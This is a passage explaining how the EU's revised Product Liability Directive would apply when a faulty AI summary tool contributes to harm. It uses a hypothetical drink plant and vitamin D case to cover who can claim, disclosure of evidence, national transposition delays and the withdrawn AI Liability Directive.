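The directive covers only damage suffered by individuals, although an insurer that has paid someone's claim may be able to take it over. Individuals can claim for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes, and for the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. They can't claim for damage to the defective product itself. Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant, writes in a guide for small firms that the old €500 threshold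 for property damage disappears (Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*).

If an AI tool failure forces the drink plant to destroy a batch, the plant cannot use the directive against the supplier because it is a company and its loss is commercial. It has to rely on its contract or on other national law. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

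Under the new rules, as under the old ones, a customer whose kidneys fail after drinking powder with far too much vitamin D can claim against the drink plant because the powder was defective. It is much less certain whether the customer could also claim against the supplier of the summary tool. The supplier might argue that "no impact on product" is information, which is not a product according to the directive's preamble, or that the manager's decision, not the software, caused the harm. No court has yet ruled on such a case under the new rules.

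If a court found the tool defective and a cause of the injury, the manager's carelessness would not reduce what the supplier owed the customer. The supplier also could not use a contract to limit its liability to the customer. It could be liable, too, for a defect caused by a faulty update, or by the lack of a necessary safety update, while it still controlled the software. The directive provides for claims against businesses such as manufacturers and importers, so a customer could not use it to sue the quality manager personally.

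The directive also makes evidence easier to get. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company being sued to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can still try to prove otherwise. The drink plant's records of its AI drafts, quotas and reviewers' test results could all become relevant, and some might help the manager more than the company.

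The directive generally needs national law before one private party can use it against another, and some countries are late in passing that law. On 4 December 2026, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky reported that Austria still had no government bill before parliament. The Commission has also withdrawn a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault in using or supplying AI had caused harm. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in late October that EU lawmakers were split over whether to try again.
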